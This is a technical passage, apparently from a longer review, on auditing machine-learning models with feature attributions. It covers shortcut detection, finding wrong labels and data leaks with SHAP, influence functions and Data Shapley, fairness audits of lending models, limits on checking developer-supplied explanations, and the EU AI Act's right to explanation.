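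The researchers used two collections of computer-generated shapes and three planted signals: a small square, a stripe and faint noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks with different starting weights. They used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier and kept the rest for testing. With so many normal networks, the classifier could learn how much explanations vary with the starting weights, which Adebayo and colleagues' comparison did not measure.

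| Planted signal | Flat shapes: all images | Flat shapes: clean images of other classes | 3D shapes: all images | 3D shapes: clean images of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

These scores are for Integrated Gradients. The "clean images of other classes" contained no planted signal and came from classes never linked to one, so a person would see nothing suspicious in their maps. For the 3D shapes, the classifier still identified the spurious networks almost perfectly.

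Cardozo and colleagues also found that SSIM can be high even when two maps are very different. In a test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise had a similarity of 0.965 to the ideal map, close to the maximum of 1. SSIM may behave differently on X-rays, but this is another reason not to rely heavily on Adebayo and colleagues' similarity figures.

An auditor cannot easily apply this approach, because the classifier learned from networks that the researchers had already labelled as spurious or normal, and each test used the same kind of signal as the training. An auditor has no labelled examples of a shortcut that nobody has thought of. She could train networks with common faults, such as tags, borders and blur, and check whether the audited model's maps resemble theirs, but this would require hundreds of training runs. The results also come from very simple images. They show that the maps contain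 useful information, but the auditor still needs a way to extract it.

### When the auditor knows the attribute but not its appearance

Some shortcuts lie between a known tag and a complete unknown. An auditor may suspect that a model uses a patient's sex to diagnose disease without knowing how sex appears in an X-ray. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, designed a method called OSCAR for this situation. It compares three networks: the one under audit, a baseline network trained on data in which sex and disease are unrelated, and a network trained to predict sex. The auditor then:

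1. makes attribution maps for all three networks on the same test images;
2. divides the images into regions and ranks the regions of each map by average score;
3. takes each region's median rank across the images, which gives one ranking per network;
4. uses regression to remove whatever the baseline network's ranking explains from the other two rankings;
5. calculates the correlation between what remains of those two rankings.

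A high correlation means that the audited network favours the same regions as the sex classifier, more than would be expected from the baseline network. Achara and colleagues found that ranking the regions within each image before combining the images was more informative than averaging the scores and then ranking.

The researchers tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in photographs of celebrities, fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. For the photographs and X-rays, only 50 of 10,000 training images went against the planted pattern. The correlations were 0.85–0.97 for the photographs, 0.76–0.92 for the X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans. As they added more exceptions, up to 40% of the training set, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the photographs.

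These results are better evidence than a check of whether a network's internal features reveal sex or gender, because a network can contain information about an attribute without relying on it. With the celebrity photographs, simple classifiers could predict gender from the baseline network's features almost as well as from the biased network's, even though the baseline network's accuracy on its worst group was much higher.

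Achara and colleagues then reduced the influence of the regions that OSCAR identified. For one network on the celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75%, while applying the same adjustments to the wrong regions left the average at 21%. This suggests that OSCAR found the right regions. For the X-rays, the same step raised worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% in one network and lowered it from 35% to 33% in another, perhaps because signs of sex are spread across the image.

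OSCAR needs images that line up, labels for the suspected attribute and enough data to train a balanced baseline network. Because it uses median ranks, it can also miss a shortcut that appears in fewer than half the images, such as the source tag. Its significance test shuffles regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions tend to have similar scores, so the test probably overstates the evidence.

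### Tracing an error back to the training images

A shortcut can also cause errors when it is missing. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The training images of sheep had a red square in the corner, and the network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such error, a Grad-CAM map highlighted the sheep but could not highlight the square, because it was not in the test image.

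Their method looks for the cause in the training images. It begins with the loss, a measure of prediction error, and calculates how the network's weights would have to change to reduce it for the test image and for a training image. The similarity of the two changes is

*S* = cos(∇_θ ℓ(test), ∇_θ ℓ(train)),

where ∇_θ ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ. A value near 1 means that further training on one image would also help with the other, and a negative value means that it would do harm. The method then calculates the gradient of *S* with respect to the training image's pixels, which shows which parts of that image affect *S* most. In the sheep example, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

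Bacha and George tested the method on a collection of small photographs. They kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in an influential image and trained the network on the result for one more step. The loss on the corresponding test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept random pixels. The advantage was statistically clear until they kept 70% of the pixels.

In a further experiment, the researchers added a coloured square to some of the training images of dogs, varying the share from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the network increasingly mistook ships with the square for dogs, and more of the highest-scoring training pixels lay inside the square. This confirms that the method can locate a shortcut, but the researchers had to put the square on the test ships to expose it.

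The method requires the model's weights and the training images. An auditor with both could also run Grad-CAM on the training images, where the red square is visible, but Bacha and George did not include that option in their comparison. Their method's main advantage may be that an auditor can use it to find which of many thousands of training images to look at.

### Testing the dataset without the model

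An auditor with access to the training data can also look for shortcuts before examining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses classifiers that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a classifier can separate the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled.

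BIMCV, one of those three, was also the source of DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positive images. Networks trained on their Spanish data also did badly elsewhere, but the two findings need not conflict. DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images from a different collection, and the networks could have used differences other than sharpness and contrast.

Even if an auditor finds that sharpness predicts the label in the training data, the delivered model may not have learned that shortcut. The auditor should therefore blur and sharpen some images and run the model on them to see whether its predictions change.

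## Searching for wrong labels and leaked answers in the training data

Besides shortcuts, training data can contain wrong labels and leaked answers. Feature attributions are little help in finding wrong labels, but they can expose some leaks.

### Why feature scores do not identify wrong records

An attribution method computes scores from a model and an input, without using the label. Two training records with the same features therefore get the same scores, even if one label is right and the other is wrong.

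Suppose a clerk mistakenly swaps 10% of the lender's repayment scores at random, turning 10s into 0s and 0s into 10s. A model that fits the averages now outputs 9 for high-income applicants and 1 for everyone else. Income's marginal Shapley value for a high-income applicant falls from 5 to 4, and postcode's stays at 0. These attribution values look normal and are the same for every high-income applicant, whether or not the label is right. The prediction errors are far more informative, because the squared error for a high-income applicant is 1 if the label is right and 81 if it is wrong.

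Attributions change more when the mistakes follow a pattern. If the clerk records 0 for every high-income applicant in the second district, the best model outputs 10 only when income and postcode are both 1. Income and postcode then each score 2.75 for the high-income applicant in the first district, although postcode has no effect on repayment. An auditor would then have reason to check the second district's records, but she would see the same scores if repayment there really were worse.

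Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested attributions on several kinds of fault, which they sorted by where the fault arises. "Data contamination" covers wrong labels and spurious signals in the training data, "model contamination" covers damaged weights, and "test-time contamination" covers inputs unlike the training data. To study wrong labels, they flipped 10% of the labels in a training set of 8,600 photographs of birds and dogs. For the same photograph, they then compared the attribution map from a network trained with the correct label to the map from a network trained with the wrong one. The structural similarity (SSIM) of the two maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods tested. SSIM may overstate the similarity, as in the tests with planted shortcuts. An auditor would also have only one of the two networks, and so could not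 make this comparison.

The methods did better when the researchers placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. Unlike a wrong label, these backgrounds are visible in the photographs. The network could then classify the bare backgrounds with 97% accuracy, and the maps highlighted the background. Their similarity to a reference map was 0.78–0.98, but these scores are inflated because the researchers built the reference partly from each method's own map of the bare background. Against a reference that simply marked the background, most methods scored 0.44–0.70, and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.1.

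Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, whether various dog-breed classifiers were ready to sell. Participants saw each model's predictions and attribution maps and used the same 1-to-5 scale as in the later 200-person study. Median ratings were 3–4 for a normal model, 2–3 for one that relied on backgrounds and 1–2 for one trained on entirely random labels. Participants rejected the model with random labels mainly because its predictions were plainly wrong, not because of its maps. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would notice a smaller share of wrong labels, which can leave most predictions correct. The network trained with 10% of its labels flipped still classified 88% of new photographs correctly.

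### Leaks that show up as dominant features

A leak is easier to find than a wrong label when it enters through one of the inputs. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a dataset for monitoring water quality, is an extreme case. In the first version of the task, 99.7% of the SHAP importance went to the columns that defined the labels and altered copies of them. The classifier had only reconstructed the labelling rule, and nobody could have seen this from its accuracy.

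A dominant feature that leaks the answer can also look reasonable. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, trained boosted trees to predict whether a student would answer the next question correctly. One of their datasets, ASSISTments 2009, has a separate row for each skill a question tests, and all of a question's rows share the same result. Of its 459,208 rows, 176,103 were such repeats. One feature was the share of the student's last ten answers that were correct. On a repeated row, those ten answers included the one the model was supposed to predict.

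This feature alone had an AUC of 0.965 on the repeated rows and 0.674 on the first copies of the questions. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After the researchers removed the repeats, the feature's mean absolute SHAP value fell from 1.384 to 0.213, and its rank from first to fifth of 13 features.

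The paper gives two accounts of how the fault was found. In one, it showed up in a screen that measured how well each feature predicted the label on its own; in the other, it showed up in tests that removed features and retrained the model, as LOCO does. Before the repair, the model's AUC rose from 0.805 without the top feature to 0.816 without the top three, which is odd if all three were useful. After the repair, AUC fell with each further removal. The SHAP ranking alone would probably not have raised suspicion, because a student's recent accuracy is reasonable for a model to rely on.

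The same project had a second leak, in a feature measuring each skill's difficulty. To keep a row's label out of its own inputs, the researchers calculated the share of correct answers among the other rows for that skill. But if 70 of 100 answers are correct, the result is 69/99 for a row with a correct answer and 70/99 for a row with an incorrect one. The trees could use this difference to predict the label. New students' rows had no such pattern, so test AUC fell from about 0.77 to 0.63, while the feature's share of total SHAP importance rose to 36%. Padi and colleagues fixed this by splitting the training rows into five groups and calculating each group's values from the other four.

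Unexpectedly low importance can also point to a data problem. The blog post *Use interpretability to improve and debug your ML model* describes a model of river flow whose errors jumped for the latest forecast dates, even though it should have had the most information for them. Its developer shuffled features within only those forecasts and found that every weather feature had zero importance, because the weather data for those dates were missing.

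### Leaks that do not stand out

A leak can be spread over so many features that none of them dominates. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) used summaries of published judgments to predict whether claims in the UK Employment Tribunal would succeed. The tribunal writes these judgments after it has decided. A language model checked the classifier's 5,000 three-word phrases and marked 200 that seemed to give away the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". The researchers then ablated these phrases and also retrained the classifier without them. The scores below are macro-F1, the average F1 score over wins, losses and other outcomes.

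| Training text | Test text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All phrases | All phrases | 62.27 |
| All phrases | Without the 200 | 60.85 |
| Without the 200 | Without the 200 | 61.62 |
| Only the 200 | Only the 200 | 56.07 |

The 200 phrases alone were almost enough for a prediction, yet removing them lowered the model's performance only slightly. The summaries may contain plenty of legitimate information, or the list may have missed many giveaways. The list is also doubtful. When two legal experts checked 30 phrases, they agreed on 73% of them, and the language model agreed with the law professor on only 53%. One supposed giveaway, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the name of a common type of claim. The differences of about one point also come from only 1,128 test claims, so chance may explain part of them.

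Leaks that duplicate one another are also hard to catch with an automatic cutoff. In *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, Upendra, Dorais and colleagues (2026) studied a pretrained model that reads labelled examples from linked tables and predicts new cases. They planted columns made from the labels in the examples, but not in the new cases, and looked for them with Integrated Gradients. With three such columns in the main table, a planted column outranked a clean one more than 90% of the time. The cutoff for flagging columns was much less reliable. On one database it caught all three leaks, but fewer than one in six flagged columns was a leak, and on another database it caught none. The researchers suspect that similar leaks sometimes split the attribution, which kept each one below the cutoff. In a setting where the leaks had done no harm,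 removing the flagged columns cut macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.56. The attributions came from a simpler substitute model, so they may not match what the real model used.

Some leaks involve no suspicious column. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured how much common mistakes inflate test AUC on eight datasets. Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set added 1.5 points on average, and 2.6 points for random forests, which can memorise individual cases. Using the test labels to choose features added 1.9 points. Sharma also added a meaningless categorical feature and replaced each of its values with the average label of the cases that shared it, including test cases. For logistic regression, this added 5.9 points when each value covered about two cases, but only 0.6 when it covered fifty. Rescaling the features before splitting the data made almost no difference.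 An auditor can find copied cases by searching for duplicate rows, and the other mistakes by reading the code that prepared the data.

### Mistaking the model for the world

Before the repair, Padi and colleagues concluded that the timing of practice mattered most in the 2009 data, because they had grouped the leaking feature with measures of timing. They have withdrawn that finding and any advice about spaced review based on it. The SHAP values may have described the faulty model correctly, but they were not evidence of how students learn.

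This kind of inference is common. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42% of them, the researchers drew conclusions about the data, such as which smartphone features customers prefer. Another 15% were ambiguous.

Ragodos and colleagues tested such conclusions by simulating 5,000 loan applications with a known linear rule, in which credit score had the largest effect and being married helped slightly. A neural network predicted approval with 86% accuracy. For one married applicant, SHAP ranked missed payments first and gave marriage a negative score.

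These two results probably have different causes. A marginal Shapley value depends partly on the feature's distance from its average. The applicant had missed no payments, compared with an average of 12, so missed payments could rank first without having the largest coefficient. Distance from the average cannot explain his negative score for marriage, because he was married and the true effect was positive. Either the network had learned the wrong relationship or the SHAP estimate was inaccurate.

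Ragodos and colleagues compared the scores with slopes, which SHAP does not estimate. This may partly explain why LIME did better in their tests. But many of the papers they reviewed had treated SHAP values as slopes. Dividing each score by the feature's distance from its average and averaging over several accurate models both helped, but errors remained. They recommend using attributions only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

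### Influence functions

To find wrong labels, an auditor needs a score for each record instead of each feature. Influence functions estimate how much the loss on a case *z*′ would rise if the developer removed training record *z*, without retraining:

(1/*n*) ∇ℓ(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*),

where *n* is the number of records, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and *H* (the Hessian) describes how the average gradient changes as the weights change. If *z*′ and *z* are the same record, the result is its self-influence. Wrong labels tend to have high self-influence because the other records give the model no reason to predict them. In the lender's data with 10% random mistakes, a high-income record with a wrong label has 81 times the self-influence of one with the right label.

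*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) flipped 20% of the labels in one class of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and detected nearly 90% of the errors. Mislabelled chest X-rays also had higher influence scores than correctly labelled ones. *f-INE* (2025) found that TracIn, which adds up self-influence over versions of the model saved during training, did slightly better than influence functions in an experiment on MNIST with 20% wrong labels.

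The estimates can be far from the true effect of removing a record. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow a record's effect through the training run. They left a record out of one training step, repeated the rest of the run, and compared the actual effects with the estimates. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.015 for a small image network to 0.84 for GPT-2. It was higher when the estimation formula matched the training algorithm and when each training step was small. Even a high correlation applies only to leaving a record out of one step, not out of the whole run.

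### Data Shapley

Data Shapley applies Shapley's formula with training records as the players. The value function *v*(*S*) measures how well a model trained only on the records in *S* performs on a separate validation set.

Suppose the lender has two records of high-income applicants, A with the correct label 10 and B with the wrong label 0. The model predicts the average label, or 5 if it has no records. If the validation applicant's true score is 10 and performance is minus the squared error, the coalition values are:

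| Training records | Prediction | *v*(*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −25 |
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −100 |
| A and B | 5 | −25 |

A's value is (25 + 75)/2 = 50 and B's is (−75 − 25)/2 = −50, so the auditor would correctly suspect B. If the validation applicant also had the wrong label 0, the values would swap and she would suspect A instead. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) finds that noise in the validation set, or a different share of borderline cases, can change the values even when the validation and training data come from the same population.

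Computing exact values requires training a model on every subset of records, but nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar records, have a fast formula. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) uses the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every subset equal weight, and flags the lowest-valued 5% of records. It finds that the best method for detecting wrong labels often picks records that have little effect on accuracy, while the best method for improving accuracy picks harmful records that are not always mislabelled. An auditor should therefore decide whether she is looking for wrong labels or for records that reduce accuracy.

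### Label audits

Confident learning trains several models, each on part of the data, and uses each one to predict labels for records it was not trained on. It flags labels that conflict with these predictions. Wrong labels are harder to find for an auditor who has only the finished model, because a network trained for long enough learns them too. The loss and gradients for the mislabeled records then shrink, and so does the records' self-influence.

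Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, get around this by using the pattern of the gradient instead of its size. Their "label-swap" audit:

1. calculates each record's gradient for some of the weights, takes absolute values and divides by their sum;
2. averages the resulting patterns for each label;
3. finds the other label whose average is most similar to the record's pattern;
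4. recalculates the pattern with that label, and flags the record if it fits better than before.

The table gives the average AUC for separating wrong labels from right ones in 11 tests with one image network, after the network had learned nearly all the wrong labels.

| Score | Extra requirements | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | None | 0.85 |
| Self-influence | None | 0.83 |
| TracIn | Versions saved during training | 0.93 |
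| Label-swap | None | 0.96 |
| Confident learning | Four more training runs | 0.97 |

The difference between label-swap and confident learning is small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues deliberately trained the networks past their best test accuracy, which makes the loss less effective. On the noisiest human labels, the AUC of the loss fell from 0.98 after two passes through the data to 0.76 after forty. An auditor who can get an early version of the model may therefore need only the loss to find wrong labels.

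Label-swap did much worse on text, with an average AUC of 0.72. In a dataset of 100 image classes, it caught 54% of the labeling errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of those between similar ones. It therefore usually undercounts wrong labels, though most of the labels it flags in images are wrong.

All these methods can miss mistakes that follow a consistent pattern. If the clerk records 0 for every high-income applicant in the second district, a model can fit those labels exactly, and each wrong record then has zero loss and zero self-influence. To find these mistakes, the auditor has to compare a sample of the labels with the borrowers' actual payments.

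## Auditing for discrimination when the developer supplies the explanation

An auditor looking for discrimination often has no repayment records. She may have only the lender's decisions and its explanations for them. Even if the explanations are accurate, she can use them to answer only part of her question.

### Use of an attribute, use of a proxy and unequal outcomes

Suppose the two districts in the lending example are two legally protected groups, with X₂ equal to 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Model F outputs 10·X₁ and ignores group membership, so its marginal Shapley value for group membership is 0 for every applicant. Yet group A averages 9 points and group B averages 1, because 90% of group A and only 10% of group B have high incomes.

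Suppose the lender also records which branch each applicant visited, and each group uses its own branch. A third model, H, outputs 10 for group A's branch and 0 for group B's. H does not use group membership either, but the branch is a perfect proxy for it because it identifies each applicant's group.

| Model | Does changing only group membership change the score? | Average score: A, B | Score with a high income: A, B |
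|---|---|---|---|
| F (income) | No | 9, 1 | 10, 10 |
| G (group membership) | Yes | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| H (branch) | No | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |

The marginal score for group membership identifies G, but the auditor has to compare applicants with the same income to distinguish F from H. Attribution can still help with H, because it assigns all the credit to the branch. She can then check how well the branch predicts group membership, and whether it predicts repayment among people with the same income. Here it predicts group membership perfectly but doesn't help predict repayment among people with the same income.

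Income is also related to group membership, but in this example it determines repayment. No attribution can settle whether a lender may use income despite the gap, because that is a legal and ethical question. Conditional Shapley values give credit to group membership under both F and H, so they do not distinguish the two cases either.

The size of the problem also depends on the definition of fairness. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) lists three common criteria. Independence requires the two groups to have equal approval rates. Separation requires the groups to have equal approval rates both among people who would repay and among people who would not. Sufficiency requires the groups to have equal repayment rates both among approved applicants and among refused ones. If the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 5, F approves 90% of group A and 10%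 of group B, which violates independence. F satisfies the other two because all its decisions are correct. G and H violate separation as well, since they approve everyone in group A who would repay and nobody in group B. The three criteria generally cannot all hold at once, so the auditor should state which one she is testing.

The auditor should also give a margin of error. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that fixed thresholds produce false alarms in small groups, such as those defined by race, gender and age together. With 20 applicants, an approval rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

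### Dividing a gap among the features

A simple way to explain a gap in average scores between two groups is to average each feature's Shapley values within each group and subtract one average from the other. By completeness, these differences add up to the gap. For F, income's marginal Shapley value averages +4 in group A and −4 in group B, so income accounts for all 8 points. With conditional Shapley values, income and group membership account for 4 points each, even though F does not use group membership.

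Amri-Jouidel and colleagues propose a decomposition in two stages. The players in the first stage are the groups. Let *v* be a rate, such as the approval rate, divided by the rate that a random classifier would have. The two groups' Shapley values are

φ_A = ½[*v*(both) + *v*(A) − *v*(B)] and φ_B = ½[*v*(both) + *v*(B) − *v*(A)].

Subtracting one from the other gives *v*(A) − *v*(B), which is the ordinary gap on a different scale. For F, with a random approval rate of 50%, the result is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, which is the 80-point gap divided by 0.5. The first stage therefore cannot detect any disparity that a direct comparison would miss, and its significance test is the standard one for comparing two proportions.

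The second stage recalculates each group's value using each subset of the features in turn, then applies Shapley's formula to the results. A feature's contribution to the gap is positive if the feature widens the gap and negative if it narrows it. This stage also tests each contribution for statistical significance.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Among people who earned more than that, the model's accuracy was about 24 percentage points higher for men than for women. Age contributed about 21.5 points to this gap and weekly working hours about 14. Years of education contributed about 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Marital status narrowed the gap by about 14.8 points.

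The sign of a feature's attribution within each group can also help the developer choose a remedy. If income raises approval rates for both men and women, but more for men, reducing the model's reliance on income narrows the gap by lowering both rates. If marital status helps men and hurts women, reducing the model's reliance on it narrows the gap by lowering the rate for men and raising the rate for women. The developer would have to retrain the model and measure the gap again to confirm these predictions.

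The contributions also depend on the rule for dividing joint effects. Under an alternative called the Equal Surplus value, age's contribution to the same gap was about 41 points. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues suggest testing each feature under five rules and accepting the majority result. The five results are not independent, because one rule is the average of two others.

A model can favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, and if the effects cancel, the gap is zero. To detect such cases, Ferrara trains a second classifier to predict a person's group from the Shapley values of the model's decisions. If the classifier does better than chance, he concludes that the model treats the groups differently. This test would flag F, because the sign of income's score correctly predicts an applicant's group 90% of the time. That result fits Ferrara's definition of unequal treatment,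 which deliberately includes indirect dependence on the group. But an auditor who thinks lenders should be allowed to use income would still need to compare applicants with equal incomes.

### How much freedom the developer has

All this assumes that a neutral party computes the attributions. But a lender accused of discrimination benefits from a reassuring explanation, and it usually chooses the method. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts* that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for such disputes because they are too ambiguous. Several methods and settings are defensible but give different results, and no agreed standard identifies the correct explanation, so a provider can choose one that suits its interests.

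The lending example shows how wide the choice can be. Under G, the high-income applicant in group A can get a score of 10, 5, 3 or 0 for group membership, depending on the value function and baseline, and all four calculations are correct. The 0 comes from comparing her with a low-income applicant from her own group. This follows Sundararajan and Najmi's published suggestion to compare a refused applicant with someone who matches her on features she cannot change. That is sensible if the aim is to tell her what she could improve, but in a discrimination audit it removes the features that matter from the explanation.

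Stating the baseline makes this visible to an expert but may not help an applicant. The auditor can protect herself by setting the output, value function and baseline before the lender runs anything. Deliberate deception is also a risk, because researchers have shown that providers can manipulate current explanation tools to produce the explanations they want.

### Checking explanations against decisions

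Outsiders might be able to catch false explanations by collecting many and looking for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data this would take.

In their setting, a model makes yes-or-no decisions. Each explanation consists of a region around the applicant's case and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions inside it. A lender might tell an applicant that it refuses people with incomes of £20,000 to £25,000 and at least two missed payments. The auditor receives a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, but cannot submit cases or inspect the model. An explanation counts as bad if its rule is wrong for at least a share γ of the people in its region, and the auditor must estimate what share of explanations are bad.

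The difficulty depends on λ, the share of the population inside the smallest region. Let ε₁ be the relative error she tolerates in γ, ε₂ the error she tolerates in her estimate, and ε the larger of the two. For any auditing method, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than

*c*₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − *c*₁ε)),

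where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. The proof requires small tolerances, an even smaller λ, and data that are continuous in at least some features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that succeeds with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of cases needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

Rules that cover small regions are hard to check because the auditor can test a rule only on other people inside its region. If the region contains 1% of the population, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten people from it. If it contains one person in a million, the sample will almost certainly include nobody from it except the applicant, and even an invented rule can match the applicant's decision. Combining weak evidence from many regions does not always help. The proof constructs models that the auditor cannot tell apart at all unless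 her sample contains on the order of 1/ε cases from the same region.

Regions shrink quickly as features are added. A region that covers half the population on each of 20 independent features contains about one person in a million. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives points on the middle sphere a different decision from points on the other two. With 20 features, any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers less than a billionth of the data.

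This is a worst-case result, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that explanations of simple tabular data can have regions large enough to audit. Passing the audit would also be only a minimum requirement, since a rule can match the decisions and still mislead. The theorem does not cover Shapley values because they do not come with a region or a rule. This does not help the auditor, who then has no stated rule to compare with the decisions on other applicants. Günther and colleagues found that Shapley values for complex models may be compatible with any decisions on those applicants.

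Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest that a third party with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data, could overcome the problem, but they leave the details to future research. Even letting the auditor submit cases of her choice would help a great deal. She could draw cases from inside one region, however small, and use about 740 queries to estimate the rule's error rate there to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. She could also change an applicant's group membership directly or compute her own attributions, so she would depend much less on the lender's explanation.

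### Explanations that reduce the queries needed

If the developer is honest, explanations can make an audit much faster. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied an auditor who submits cases of her choice to a confidential model and receives a decision and a truthful explanation for each. She knows the type of model and wants to find out whether changing one feature alone can ever change the decision.

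Without explanations, she can test random pairs of cases that differ only in that feature. If the two cases get different decisions in 1% of such pairs, she needs to test about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. Yadav and colleagues compared this method with auditing that uses three kinds of explanation.

Counterfactual explanations helped most. For a linear classifier, a single query is enough, because the nearest input with the opposite decision always lies in the direction of the model's weights and so differs from the original in every feature with a nonzero weight. If income has a weight of 3 and group membership a weight of 1, the counterfactual changes group membership by a third as much as income. The proof assumes that features can take any value, including fractional group membership, which no person could have. If the lender offers only realistic counterfactuals, one that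 changes income alone does not prove that the model ignores the group.

Anchors, which give a range of feature values within which the decision stays the same, may not help an auditor. A developer can supply a truthful anchor that covers only cases further from the decision boundary, which adds no information beyond the decision itself. With typical anchors, however, an auditor estimated a linear model's weights on one income dataset more accurately than without them, using less than half as many queries.

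For decision trees, the explanation was the path of splits that led to the decision. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of nodes in the tree, but the averages were far lower:

| Dataset and tree depth | Nodes | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, depth 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Income, depth 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, depth 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
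| Credit default, depth 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The method stops when the feature appears on a path. That proves the tree splits on the feature, but a tree can give the same decision on both sides of a split. The auditor should therefore change the feature and confirm that a decision changes.

These savings disappear if the auditor has to verify the explanations. To check an anchor's stated accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, she needs the same roughly 740 queries. If the decision changes with the feature in 5% of pairs, testing only 59 random pairs would find one such pair with 95% probability. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors not to use anchors when the developer may be lying. An auditor can check a counterfactual's decision with one query, but proving that no closer counterfactual exists can be very hard.

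More queries won't help if the developer answers them with a different model from the one that makes its decisions. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries. The auditor could also resubmit past applicants and compare the answers with the original decisions. A model can still pass this whole audit while producing unequal outcomes, as F would.

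### The right to an explanation in the EU

According to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the article matters to lenders.

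On its face, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, kept that general date, according to its text on EUR-Lex. It postponed some duties, including those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. But it set no later date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

The position is less clear than those dates suggest. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until those rules apply. A transitional rule in the amended Article 111, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also limits the Act's coverage of high-risk systems already in use before Chapter III's application date. The Act covers them only if their design later changes significantly,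 with a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Read literally, this could exempt an unchanged private credit model from Article 86 altogether. The recital that explains the new dates does not mention Article 86.

Article 86 does not prescribe a method, and an attribution alone would probably not satisfy it. An attribution can help identify the main elements of a decision, but it does not describe the system's role in the procedure, such as whether an employee reviewed the system's score or could overrule it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Attributions only partly do this. If income has a large negative attribution, an applicant knows to check whether the lender recorded her income correctly, but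 she cannot tell what income would have been enough. Under G, an attribution computed with a baseline from her own group would not show her that group membership had decided her case.

EU data protection law also gives people a right to information about automated decisions. AlgoSoc cites an opinion by an Advocate General of the EU's Court of Justice, who said this right covers both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which a counterfactual shows more directly than an attribution does.

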